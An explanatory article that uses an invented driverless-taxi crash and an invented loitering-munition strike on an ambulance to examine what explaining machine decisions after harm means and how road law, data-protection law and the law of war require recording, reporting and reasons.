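# Explaining the decisions of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons after something goes wrong

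## What it means to explain a machine's decision after harm

Some machines now make potentially lethal choices without a person approving each one. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do the whole task of driving within set conditions, with no human driver watching the road. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, but a human driver remains responsible for watching the road. An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages a target without a human operator intervening in those steps. When one of these machines harms someone, an inquiry has to establish why it acted as it did and explain this in a form that other people can check and act on.

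After an ordinary crash or a mistaken shot, investigators can start by asking the driver or the gunner. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, sees this as the main difference between human and machine error. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), he writes that others can identify people's errors and learn from them, but that it may be impossible to find out in time, or at all, what went wrong in an AI process. This comparison may overstate how well human errors can be explained, because people's accounts of their own split-second decisions are often poor. Machine decisions are also easier to investigate in one way, because engineers can run the same software on the same inputs again if the right data survive.

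### Two invented cases

A driverless taxi is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street at dusk. A woman carrying a large umbrella steps out from behind a parked van. The taxi's sensors detect her 30 metres ahead, but it doesn't brake until she is 8 metres ahead, and it hits her at about 29 km/h. Hard braking stops a car from 50 km/h in about 12 metres, so the taxi could have started braking more than a second after detecting her and still stopped in time. The case resembles the "Molly problem" of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) uses the problem to show why such vehicles need explaining.

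The other case concerns a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives onto it. A unit sets one to attack military trucks and launches it over a stretch of road. Forty minutes later it destroys an ambulance with a red cross painted on its roof and two wounded people inside.

### How the machines are built

Many driving systems are modular. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a label, position and speed. A prediction module estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, a planning module chooses a path and speed, and a control module turns the plan into steering and braking. The data passed between modules is more or less readable ("pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, moving left"), so an investigator can look for the stage where the error began.

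The alternative to a modular design is a single neural network that engineers train end to end, from camera images straight to driving commands. Omeiza and colleagues describe a research system like this that outputs acceleration and change of course. Nothing between the image and the command has to correspond to "pedestrian". The system's builders added a second model that generates a sentence about each action and highlights parts of the image. The sentences may read well but misreport how the driving network works. One reason for concern, according to Omeiza and colleagues, is that most of the datasets behind such methods contain video of the surroundings but no data on the car's internal state. Modular design only partly solves the problem, because the perception module is usually a neural network too, and engineers who can read its label still can't trace how it got from the pixels to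 that label.

For an inquiry into a weapon, the most important distinction is how far humans were involved in the decision. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which states are negotiating under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system much as above, by its ability to identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), counts the absence of human intervention from the moment of activation. By that count, the last human decision in the ambulance case came forty minutes before the strike, when the unit launched the drone.

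A decision-support system, by contrast, proposes or ranks targets, and a human decides whether to attack. Suppose the same recognition software had sent an officer an image with the label "military truck", and the officer had approved the strike. An inquiry would then have to explain two decisions, the software's and the officer's. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, write that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to a lethal attack, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it. They add that the distinction can blur in practice, because an officer who relies too heavily on the software may passively approve whatever it recommends.

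A machine can be autonomous without being hard to explain. Blanchard and Bruun note that some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons, but it is easy to explain why a mine went off. The difficulty comes from learned software, whose rules no person wrote down.

### What happened, how it came about, and why this

An inquiry has to answer what happened, how it came about, and why the system did this and not something else. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, sorts such questions by the reasoning they require. What-questions require inferring unobserved events from observed ones. How-questions require looking for the causes whose removal would have prevented the event. Why-questions are the hardest, because they require mentally undoing events and simulating others that never happened.

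The taxi's log can fully establish what happened, including the taxi's speed and position, its detection of the woman at 30 metres, its braking at 8 metres and the impact. The log may also show much of how it happened. Suppose that for the 1.6 seconds between detection and braking, the perception module labelled the woman "roadside object". Everything downstream of perception then worked as its designers intended. The prediction module forecast that she would stay where she was, the planning module held the taxi's speed, and the taxi braked as soon as the label changed to "pedestrian".

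None of this explains why the software labelled her a roadside object rather than a pedestrian. The umbrella may have hidden the outline of her head and shoulders. The training images may have included too few people at dusk. Or an engineer may have raised the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian after passengers complained about unnecessary braking. The log is consistent with all three explanations, but each calls for a different repair and implicates different people.

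The ambulance case has the same gap. The munition's log might show the launch, the search area, the label "military truck" with a score of 0.91, the attack threshold of 0.85, and the dive. Investigators could plot the flight to the metre and still not know why an ambulance scored 0.91. A heat-sensing camera may not have picked up a painted cross. The ambulance may have shared a chassis with an army truck. Or the network may have learned to rely on something incidental, such as the dust that convoys raised in the training footage. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) cites a similar error by an image classifier, which can mistake a dog for a wolf because there is snow in the picture.

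### Cause, reason and justification

"Why" is ambiguous even when everyone agrees on what happened. Miller borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" (the cause) and "what for?" (the purpose). Planets are round because of physics and their roundness serves no purpose, while ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll.

The cause of a machine's output is whatever produced it, such as particular pixel values passing through a particular network with a particular threshold. The reason is what the system was built to respond to. When the taxi braked, the two coincided, because a pedestrian in the road triggered the braking and the designers had built the taxi to brake for pedestrians in the road. In the 1.6 seconds before that, the label "roadside object" had a cause but no corresponding reason, since no one designed the software to classify women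 with umbrellas as roadside objects. An investigator who tries to find out what the taxi "was thinking" is looking for something that is not there.

A justification is an account of why an act was acceptable. Miller observes that it need not describe how the decision was actually made. The taxi's manufacturer might argue that braking hard for every uncertain shape would cause rear-end collisions. The unit that launched the munition might argue that the road had carried only military traffic for two days. Both arguments could be sound, but neither explains the mislabelling. People can easily offer or accept a justification when the question was about the cause, particularly when the cause is unknown.

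The same confusion can arise when the outcome is good. Boothby's Lieber Institute article raises the possibility that a system passes its tests by reaching right answers for the wrong reasons, then later applies the same logic with disastrous results. A munition that had learned to detect dust would have struck real trucks throughout its trials. Each strike would have been justifiable, so nobody would have had reason to ask what caused it.

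### Why people ask "why this and not that"

According to the research that Miller reviews, people who ask for an explanation want to know why one thing happened rather than another that they expected. They seldom want all the causes, which may go back indefinitely. Philosophers call the event the fact and the expected alternative the foil, and they call an answer of this form a contrastive explanation. People often leave the foil unstated, but whether an answer is any good depends on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example that Elmo's thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

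So "why did the taxi hit her?" is several questions. One is why it braked late rather than in time, and the answer is the label. Another is why it braked rather than swerved, and the answer might be that a bus was coming the other way. With the munition, "the score exceeded the threshold" explains why it attacked the ambulance rather than flying on. If a real army truck stood 200 metres away, that answer would not explain why it attacked the ambulance rather than the truck, and an investigator would have to compare the two scores.

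A foil can also be something that happened. A follow-up paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), distinguishes two questions: why an algorithm gave this output rather than an imagined one, and why it gave this output now but a different one on another occasion. Investigators may find the second question more useful. If the same taxi braked in time for a man on the same street a week earlier, they can compare two sets of recorded inputs instead of guessing what would have happened.

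*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) gives some evidence that contrast helps. In its study of explanations for automated driving, "why not" answers did most for participants' understanding, though people can understand an answer that is wrong. Relying on contrast alone can also leave out a cause that was present in both fact and foil, because a contrastive answer covers only what differs between them. That narrower scope is what makes it easier to produce. Miller cites the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions have no foil and call for an unbroken causal chain. They mean questions asked out of curiosity, but a safety investigation seems to need the chain as well. If the taxi was going too fast for a street lined with parked vans, its speed contributed to the death whatever label the software gave the woman.

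### Explainability and its neighbours

Explainability means that someone can explain a system's particular decisions to a person who needs to know why it made them. Interpretability is how well people can understand a model's internal workings. Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through records to the data, software versions and people that produced it. In the taxi case, investigators could trace the label to the version of the perception software, and from there to the engineer who last changed the threshold, but this alone would not show that the threshold caused the harm.

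These terms matter mostly after an event, although engineers have to provide for them beforehand. Predictability, by contrast, is the degree to which people can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) summarises a UN webinar at which one panellist distinguished it from accuracy. The panellist described accuracy as the share of correct answers on a particular test set, and predictability as anticipating how a weapon will function across the full range of circumstances in which a force expects to use it. A commander needs predictability before launch, and a later explanation is no substitute for it.

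Predictability and intelligibility do not guarantee each other. A network can behave consistently for years without anyone understanding it, and a tangle of hand-written rules can surprise the people who wrote them, even though they can reconstruct each decision afterwards. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, asks for both, that military AI do what people expect and do it for intelligible reasons. Interpretability would help people predict what a system will do and explain what it did. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the weapons campaign group Article 36, treats opacity as an obstacle both to predicting outcomes and to holding anyone accountable for them.

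Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision, as opposed to a plausible story. Doubts about faithfulness arise chiefly with post-hoc explanations, which someone produces after the decision, often by a method separate from the system that made it. One such method fits a small, readable model to the outputs of a large opaque one. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, points out that the small model is only an approximation, and quotes critics who call the result "ersatz understanding". Being persuasive does not show that an explanation is faithful. Miller remarks that where the aim is to win a user's trust, a convincing but less likely explanation could serve better than the true cause. That might be acceptable for a film recommendation, but in an inquiry into a death it would mislead the court.

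Definitions of these terms vary. NIST, the US standards institute, says in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) that transparency answers "what happened", explainability "how" and interpretability "why", while Beaudouin and colleagues treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms. The panellists in Richard's summary warned that technical and policy communities use the same words for different things, and they called explainability an unsolved problem for neural networks. Diplomats are nonetheless writing such terms into draft rules. One draft paragraph, which the ICRC (2026) discusses in an August working paper, would require predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability together. If the rules require an "explainable" weapon without defining the word, a manufacturer could hand over a general description of the network and claim to have complied.

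### Who asks, and what for

Explanations can come before, during or after an event. In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger call the last kind forensic. They add that courts may also need "second-order explanations", which are accounts of what the system or its maker told users before and during operation. If the taxi had carried a safety driver, a court would want to know whether and when any warning reached that person.

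| Who asks | What the answer must let them do |
|---|---|
| Victims and families | Learn that an automated system was involved, understand what it did, and decide whether to bring a claim |
| Investigators | Find the contributing causes and recommend changes that would prevent a repetition |
| Courts | Decide whether the product was defective or a user at fault, and whether that caused the harm |
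| Regulators | Decide whether the other vehicles running the same software may stay on the road |
| Commanders | Decide whether to go on using the weapon, and within what limits |
| Engineers | Reproduce the error, correct it, and check that the correction works |

Different people need different explanations of the same failure. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a partly automated car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can step in. Engineers need details of every subsystem to debug the failure. Courts need a level of detail somewhere between the two. Buiten and colleagues think a judge may want failure rates for the whole fleet, but can sometimes assign liability without knowing exactly what happened inside the machine, by asking whether the producer tested it adequately for the place where it was operating.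 They would not let a producer escape liability by arguing that nobody knows what happened because the machine uses artificial intelligence.

In practice, fewer people get an explanation when the machine is a military weapon. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, which lets a force's own operators understand a system, from external transparency towards anyone else, and finds that armed forces are much more willing to offer the internal kind. The commander who launched the munition may well get an explanation, but the families of the people in the ambulance are asking as outsiders, often from another country, about a weapon whose workings are secret.

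## What road law requires

In the invented case, the law may already have placed four kinds of duty on the taxi's manufacturer before the crash: to record data, to report crashes to an authority, to open its files to investigators, and to give reasons for what the vehicle did. Lawmakers have written detailed rules on recording and reporting, patchier ones on access to files, and very little on giving reasons.

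### The UN rules of 2026

Many countries take their vehicle rules from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva. In June 2026 the forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two legal texts because countries belong to two different treaties. One of them, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. It binds a country only once that country puts it into domestic law (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

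UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those members of the draft on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. Officials are still working out how to apply both texts, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a guidance document from November.

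Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises the January draft. Vehicles must carry a data storage system for automated driving that is "capable of recording safety-relevant ADS [automated driving system] performance data", and manufacturers must "report critical and significant occurrences". Before approval, a manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

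The reports matter more under the draft rules than under older vehicle rules, because regulators who accept a manufacturer's safety argument in advance need a way to find out later if it was wrong. According to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass marks.

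In February, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, supported the global regulation but objected to several of its terms. A crash could become reportable because someone needed "medical attention", which the Alliance thought might cover a person who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. It could also become reportable because a vehicle was towed away, although minor sensor damage can leave an automated car undrivable. The taxi crash would be reportable under any sensible threshold. The Alliance also wrote that manufacturers would have to supply "occurrence analyses, and root cause determinations", which is the closest the UN rules come to a duty to give reasons.

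Those reports go to authorities. The Alliance complained that the draft opened the recorder's data to "authorized entities" without defining them, so the injured woman can't tell from the phrase whether she or her lawyer would qualify. The text also requires no report when a vehicle in difficulty stops in an unsafe place, as the engineering body SAE pointed out in an April proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). By the same month, according to GlobalAutoRegs, officials had settled guidance on templates for short-term and periodic reports. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a European Commission proposal from October to refine the classes of occurrence with more objective measures, so the Alliance's complaint about vagueness seems to have had some substance.

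### European type-approval

Since 2022, the EU has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Under type-approval, an authority checks a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, run between fixed points, or park themselves. A driverless taxi confined to one city would fall into the first group.

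The regulation defines in-service reporting as data that a manufacturer supplies as evidence of how safely its system performs "in the field". Its annexes require the manufacturer to notify safety-critical occurrences without delay, report within a month on occurrences that it needs to remedy, and report every year on performance in the field. Notifications go to the approval authorities, the market surveillance authorities and the Commission. These provisions do not require anyone to send this information to victims.

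The taxi's only error was mislabelling the pedestrian. The regulation treats this as a safety matter even though no component broke, because it covers "operational safety", which includes hazards from "functional insufficiencies" such as "false/missed detection". The manufacturer therefore could not excuse the error by arguing that there was no "fault", which the regulation defines as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure.

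In their application for approval, manufacturers must also give a "general explanation of the main design provisions" that keep the system safe under faults, disturbances and conditions outside its limits, and outline the software architecture. An investigator could use these documents to learn how the taxi was supposed to work, but they can't explain a particular decision because they were written before the taxi made it. Manufacturers must also define a software identification number, which makes it easier to trace the approval to particular software.

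The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026, mainly to allow self-parking systems in unlimited numbers. Other fully automated vehicles remain under a small-series scheme limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The manufacturer's safety management must now also extend, through contracts or other arrangements, to "any organization involved in the development, manufacturing, or in-use deployment of its ADS". If a supplier wrote the taxi's perception software, the manufacturer should already have an arrangement with that supplier when an inquiry begins, although the supplier's engineers may still be unable to explain why the network produced its label.

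### The AI Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build in logging and to give users enough information to interpret the output. Article 2(2) exempts products under the EU's vehicle type-approval laws, including driverless taxis, from almost all of these duties. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes new vehicle rules, so they apply to cars only if the Commission includes them in those rules. The Commission adopted the March 2026 amendment before that instruction took effect, and the amendment's recitals do not mention the AI Act.

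Because of the same carve-out, the woman in the road can't invoke Article 86 of the Act, which gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions, for example about credit or employment, a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the Act's high-risk duties. The delay would make little difference to a crash victim, since those duties never applied directly to the car.

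### The United Kingdom

During the Law Commission's preliminary consultation on automated vehicles, the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, recommended that decision-making systems be "available, and able, to be interrogated post-incident". It added that their decisions "must be explainable" and that manufacturers should store key data from before, during and after an accident. Omeiza and Kunze, who quote the recommendation in *2.8 Explainability*, complain that the consultation paper did not explain more fully what this would require.

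Parliament adopted the part about data but not the part about explainability. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can require information to be collected and shared as a condition of authorising a vehicle to drive itself. The company responsible for how the vehicle drives, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds information it must provide. The offence is more serious if someone dies or suffers serious injury. The idea comes from the "duty of candour" in the joint final report of the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission.

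A company can be candid about its system's decision without being able to explain it. Suppose the taxi company hands over everything it has, and its engineers truthfully say they don't know why the network labelled a woman with an umbrella as a roadside object. Under the laboratory's proposal, the company would still have been at fault for fielding a system whose decisions nobody could explain.

The Act creates statutory inspectors who can investigate incidents involving automated vehicles, enter premises and require people to provide information. Their task is to find out what happened and reduce the risk of a repetition, not to decide blame or liability. Their powers are perhaps the closest that British law comes to "interrogation" after an incident, although the inspectors get their answers from people and records rather than from the system itself. In 2025 the government planned to bring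 the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, and it left most reporting deadlines to later regulations.

### The United States

No federal authority approves a car's design before sale in the United States. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intervenes afterwards. Its main source of information on automated driving is the Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, which requires named companies to report crashes. The order covers crashes in which an automated driving system, or driver assistance that both steers and controls speed, was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

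Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a serious crash within five days of learning of it. Serious crashes include those in which an automated vehicle strikes a pedestrian and those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000. On the form, the company gives facts such as the place, the speed before impact and the injuries, along with a short narrative. A company could complete the form accurately for the taxi without mentioning the label.

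The order's legal footing was uncertain in 2026. NHTSA needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the reports. In March, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) announced plans to seek an extension of "a currently approved information collection". In its later notice, NHTSA instead requested a three-year "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the approval expired in between. Federal law generally protects people from penalties for ignoring an information request that lacks valid approval, so a lapse could weaken the order until the budget office acts. The agency also says it has streamlined the requirements to reduce the burden on companies and concentrate on safety-critical information.

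NHTSA can obtain information that the form doesn't contain. When it investigates a possible defect, it can compel a manufacturer to produce documents and answer written questions, which may well include why a vehicle behaved as it did. But the agency must first open an inquiry and ask, and the manufacturer has no standing duty to work out the answer beforehand.

In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, described plans for new federal requirements on how automated vehicles behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA will first ask the public and the industry to help identify "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure them, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. The plans followed incidents in which Waymo's cars drove through construction zones at speed and failed to stop for school buses.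 Morrison wants standards that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, but the reported plan doesn't require anyone to explain a vehicle's decisions.

One legal reason for that emphasis is that federal motor vehicle safety standards must be objective and measurable, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out. A regulator can test whether a car stops for a school bus, but it would struggle to write an objective test for an explanation. The Alliance argues that duties to document and report belong in ordinary regulations, where NHTSA already puts them. If the United States ever adopts the UN rule on root causes, it will probably do so through those regulations. In January, NHTSA asked for public comments on the UN draft, including how it might relate to domestic action. The Alliance urged the agency to avoid making companies report the same crash twice.

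### California, Germany and China

California goes further than the federal government on recording. Its Vehicle Code requires an automated vehicle to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be preserved for three years. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has long required manufacturers to report collisions within 10 days. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car with no driver breaks a traffic law. The notice documents the violation but does not establish its cause.

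One older Californian rule did require something like reasons. From 2018, companies testing automated cars had to report annually each time the automated system disengaged, and describe what triggered it in language a non-technical person could understand. Few road rules have set any standard for how understandable an account must be. But this one mostly applied to events in which nobody was hurt, and in 2025 the department proposed to replace these reports with reports of system failures.

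German law is unusual in giving people with a legal claim a way to obtain the data. Under section 63a of the Road Traffic Act, cars that can take over driving from a human must record when control passes between the driver and the system. After an accident, the car's keeper must arrange for a third party to receive the data if that person needs it to pursue or defend a legal claim. For vehicles that can drive without any driver, section 1g requires the keeper to store more data, including the vehicle's position and the status of its software, and to give it to the federal motor transport authority on request. A claimant could use such data to show who or what was driving, but it might not explain why the system acted as it did.

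China made recorders compulsory through a national standard, GB 44497-2024, which took effect in January 2026. That month, China's delegate told the UN working party that the country was basing its national regulation for automated driving on the UN draft, "with additional and more detailed provisions", according to the session records at GlobalAutoRegs.

### A voluntary standard that does ask for reasons

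The clearest requirement to give reasons is in IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021. It sets out how transparent an autonomous system should be to different groups, including users, bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For each group, it defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) up to 5. A developer or customer chooses the level that suits the system, and can choose different levels for different groups.

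At level 1, users get documentation that sets out the system's general principles and how it is expected to behave in example situations. Level 2 adds interactive training in which they can practise using it. At level 3, users can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, they can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user. For accident investigators, the levels rise from basic records of operation towards logs of the system's decisions and the reasons for them.

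A passenger in the taxi could therefore ask, at level 3, "why did you brake?" and get the answer "pedestrian ahead". The answer would be true but would omit the 1.6 seconds in which the taxi did not brake. It would also not help the woman outside, who belongs to a different group and for whom the manufacturer might have set a lower level. A regulator who wanted to borrow from the standard would have to name the group and the level, because a rule that only required compliance with IEEE 7001 could let the manufacturer choose both. A harder problem is that a system can log a reason for each decision that does not reflect what produced the decision.

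### Does data-protection law give a crash victim a right to explanation?

Writers on automated vehicles often cite a "right to explanation" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. The National Physical Laboratory relied on this right when it asked for explainable decisions "similar to GDPR". Omeiza and Kunze list it among rules too general to specify what particular technologies and groups of people need.

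The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does give people some right to an explanation of automated decisions. If a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, as described in Article 22, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding recital, and scholars argued for years about whether the articles created a right to one. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the point in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data.

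The woman in the road is in a much weaker position. She would have to show that the taxi made a decision about her within the meaning of Article 22. The effect on her was certainly significant, but the recital's examples are refusals of credit and online recruitment. The manufacturer would argue that the taxi was deciding its own speed and never assessed her as a person, and might add that the label "roadside object" is hardly personal data. These arguments are not obviously right, since the label came from camera images in which someone might recognise her, but no court appears to have ruled on them in a case involving a vehicle.

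Even if she won, the explanation would concern how the system processed her data, but the cause of the crash might be training images of other people or an engineer's change to the confidence threshold. If she had died, her family could not request an explanation, because the GDPR does not cover the data of the dead unless national law extends it.

She has a stronger right to a copy of her own personal data, usually within a month. That could include the footage of her stepping into the road. It is doubtful that data-protection law will also get her the reason for the taxi's decision, so the common claim that it does is mostly wrong for a crash victim.

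### How far the rules reach

| Rule | Duty | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and Regulation No. 185 | Record; report occurrences, with root causes according to the Alliance | Authorities; undefined "authorized entities" for recorder data | Short-term and periodic reports, once the rules apply |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Record; report | Approval and market surveillance authorities; the Commission | Without delay, within a month, or yearly |
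| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Record and share information; open files | Government; statutory inspectors | Mostly left to regulations |
| US Standing General Order | Report | NHTSA | Five days if serious, otherwise monthly |
| California | Record; report | Department of Motor Vehicles | Data kept three years; report within 10 days |
| German Road Traffic Act | Record; open data | Transport authority; some claimants | On request |
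| GDPR | Provide personal data; explain some decisions | The living person concerned | Usually one month |
| IEEE 7001 (voluntary) | Give reasons at higher levels | Users, investigators and others | Immediate for users at level 3 |

The UN requirement to report root causes comes closer than any other binding vehicle rule to demanding the reason for a decision, but a manufacturer could read it narrowly. It might report that the root cause of the taxi crash was "misclassification of a pedestrian". That would be true, and enough for an official who wanted to count such errors across a fleet, but it would not show whether the cause was the umbrella, the shortage of training images at dusk or the raised threshold. An authority that wants more could keep the case open until the manufacturer shows which it was, for instance by rerunning the recorded images with the old threshold. Whether authorities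 will insist on that depends on the guidance they are still writing, and on whether the taxi stored enough data for the test.

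## What the law of war and military policy require

An outside regulator can demand answers from a company after a car crash, but the legal duty to investigate the strike on the ambulance falls first on the state that launched the munition. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires states to investigate suspected violations, review new weapons and take precautions in attack. None of these rules mentions explainability, but all of them are harder to follow if nobody can work out why a weapon did what it did.

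### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of the wounded, and to bring them to court. Additional Protocol I of 1977 also requires commanders to report breaches to the competent authorities. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, even states that have not joined the protocol must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their forces.

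This duty arises when a crime is suspected, but most war crimes require intent or something close to it, and nobody meant to hit the ambulance. A military lawyer who accepted on the first day that "the software misidentified the vehicle" might close the file before anyone asked why the network gave an ambulance a score of 0.91. The answer could determine whether there was a crime. If the network had made the same mistake in trials and someone fielded it anyway, the strike would look very different from an unforeseeable error. Investigators may therefore need to know why the network made the mistake before they can tell whether the law requires them to investigate it.

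In 2019, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy published non-binding guidelines recommending that armed forces record their operations and assess every reported incident before deciding what kind of investigation it needs.

### The duty to review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

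Reviewers want to know how a weapon will behave. They could approve the munition because it did well in trials, without learning what its network relied on, so a munition that had learned to detect dust might pass.

Software also makes it harder to decide when a weapon needs review. Engineers can change the munition overnight by retraining its network or lowering the attack threshold from 0.95 to 0.85. At UN talks in Geneva in September 2026, states disagreed about whether such changes should require a fresh review. The United Nations' transcripts of the talks, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), are automatic and unofficial, and sometimes garble a phrase. Pakistan's delegate argued that fresh reviews matter more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Russia's delegate called the paragraph about them superfluous, arguing that an ordinary legal review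 already covers the point. The United Kingdom wanted a fresh review only for changes with a "material" impact on targeting or effects, which it said was a more familiar standard for reviewers. Lowering the threshold ought to meet that standard, because the munition would then attack more vehicles whose identification is doubtful.

It can also be unclear what a review should cover. The definition produced by the Geneva talks includes any combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can find and attack a target by itself. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, one device may supply the image, another may validate the target and a third may fire, and that these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sensors that are not weapons might then need an Article 36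 review because they could supply data for an autonomous attack. Investigators would also have to establish which devices in the network took part before asking why any of them produced its output.

### The duty to take precautions

Under Article 57 of the same protocol, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. Much of this is also customary law. In the ambulance case, the people who launched the munition could verify only that military trucks used the road, and nobody was watching when the ambulance drove along it forty minutes later.

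According to the United Nations transcript, a delegate from Utrecht University told the Geneva talks that predictability "does not appear in IHL instruments as a discrete legal requirement". The delegate added that precautions depend on it, because nobody can weigh effects they can't foresee. Switzerland similarly asked how a force could assess civilian harm from a system whose effects it couldn't predict.

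That argument supports predictability more directly than explainability. The case for explainability becomes stronger after the first mistake. If investigators find that the munition's heat-sensing camera can't pick up a painted cross, the commander can stop using the munition on roads that ambulances use. Without that finding, the commander has to withdraw the weapon or risk a second mistaken strike, and a court might later ask whether a commander who kept using it had taken feasible precautions.

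### How "explainable" entered and left the Geneva text

The talks took place under the CCW, in a Group of Governmental Experts open to all 128 parties. From 2024 to September 2026 the group worked on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group acts by consensus, so a single state can block wording it opposes.

The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as positions shifted. The version of 12 May 2025 probably called for systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists only partial revisions later that year, to the definition of the weapons. In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted the four concepts restored (*Box IV*, 2026), so the chair had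 evidently removed them in the meantime.

The 18 December 2025 version of the text by the GGE on LAWS contains none of the four words. It instead asks states to ensure, through testing and training, that the right people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. The testing should include realistic simulations, and the training should cover operators and the chain of command. States should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through learning during an operation. All of these measures concern what people know before or during an attack. Only one provision covers what happens afterwards, by requiring "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations.

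The four words appeared again in paragraph 39(c) of the draft report of July 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph. It argued that the paragraph, together with a ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practical form.

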